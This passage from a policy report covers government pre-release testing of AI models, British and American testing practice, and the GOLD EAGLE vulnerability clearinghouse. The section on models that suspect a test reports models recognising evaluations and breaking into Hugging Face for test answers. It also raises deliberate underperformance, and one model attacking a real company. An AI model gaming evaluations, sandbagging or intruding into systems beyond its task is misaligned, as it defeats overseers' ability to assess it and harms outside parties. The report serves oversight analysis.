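The developer can also change the product after officials have tested it, for example by training the model further, connecting it to new tools or adjusting its filters. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary published on the website LessWrong, describes Fable and Mythos as the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A hacking test of the shared model would show how dangerous it is without the classifiers, but not whether they work, and Anthropic can replace them without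 changing the model. Officials reduce this problem by asking for near-final versions, and could reduce it further by testing again after release, as CAISSI's agreements allow.

Testers and developers must then agree on how serious a finding is. In June, the administration and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak. Anthropic says it has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks. A common standard would make such disputes easier to settle, but the companies writing it also sell the models it would be used to judge.

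### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation gives a model a chance to misbehave and records what it does. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation, a problem that more time would not solve.

Testers want to know what a model does when it believes the situation is real, and at most 4% of the cases in this test could have provided that evidence. However, a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, and many test scenarios look artificial enough to make suspicion reasonable.

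To tell whether a model suspects it is being tested, testers usually read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on models that reason in writing about how they will be graded. If a model still had these suspicions but stopped writing them down, testers would lose their warning and the problem would remain.

The NSA's benchmark measures skill rather than conduct, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the result less. A model would have to perform badly on purpose to stay under the threshold, and no public evidence suggests that one has done so in the government's tests. Cheating can also distort a score, since a model that steals the answers will look more skilled than it is. CAISSI has published a research post on the subject, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. OpenAI's models appear to have been looking for a test's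 solutions when they broke into Hugging Face.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more dangerous during the test. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Reviewers therefore have to isolate hacking tests from real systems, whatever the model believes.

### British and American practice

AISI does similar work to CAISSI with far more money. The table uses figures from ABC News and Gold.

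| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | Roughly 30 | About three times as many |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary arrangements |
| Public reports on American models | Paused since June 2026 | Published as recently as December 2026 |

The difference in publication matters at least as much as the difference in funding. AISI's December report included an unfavorable result for a named American model, and its August incident report described one of AISI's own failures. Other testers can learn from both reports.

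Gizmodo reported in June that CAISSI had paused its public reports, and Congress began asking why in August. The pause was apparently still in place in November, when the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. It may not have been complete, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on June 16. That assessment could help an American company decide whether to use a Chinese model, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether to trust an American one.

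The government's highway safety agency, by contrast, crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Publishing everything about an AI model would be riskier, since a description of a jailbreak could help people use it. CAISI could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the problem, which took one business day in the case of ChatGPT Agent.

Britain's AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, which is also a weakness of the American framework. AISI's larger budget did not help with Mythos 5.1.

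### GOLD EAGLE, from flaw to repair

Early access to a model protects a bank or hospital only if someone repairs the flaws that the model can exploit. The administration launched the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for this purpose on July 14, 12 days after the June order's deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, with voluntary help from AI developers, open-source programmers and operators of critical infrastructure.

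Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, an online platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools, including AI, check the reports, remove duplicates and rank them by urgency. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then work with the software's maker to repair the flaw before it becomes public. GOLD EAGLE also sends confirmed findings to federal agencies and infrastructure operators, who still have to install the repair. The law firm Wiley Rein advises companies in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) to keep reporting attacks in progress through the existing channels.

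The Coordination Center may not be able to keep up. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, said it lacked the funding for enough analysts, and reports could wait weeks or even months, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Suppose officials reviewing a model found a flaw in banking software on September 5, and the model was due to reach trusted partners on October 1. If an analyst took three weeks to get to the report, the software's maker would have to write a repair and the banks would have to install it within five days. Officials could avoid the queue by reporting the flaw directly to the maker, as most researchers do.

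To find new flaws in the software that banks and hospitals use, reviewers have to run the model on that software. A benchmark only scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. The public does not know whether the framework's terms allow officials to use a submitted model for this kind of search.

Security experts disagreed about whether the country needed GOLD EAGLE. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, said the private sector was already "doing a great job" and wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships under Trump. The Linux Foundation and Chainguard had started similar programs, as had IBM with Red Hat. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, still saw an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it, which could help a small water utility with no security team. Moussouris thought the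 Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers that CISA and the Coordination Center had built over decades. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers.

Companies may hesitate to contribute for legal reasons. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect a company that reported a flaw in its own product. The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress had renewed only temporarily.

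The public knows little about what GOLD EAGLE has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) said it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but did not say how many had been received or repaired. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic said it would take part. A month later, the publication reported that it was still unclear how much value the program would create.

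Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Repair time would be a useful measure. The security company Mandiant said in March that repairs came an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, so GOLD EAGLE would be helping if that delay shrank for the flaws it handled. The number of incoming reports would be a much less useful measure, because AI models can produce thousands of them even if nobody fixes the software.
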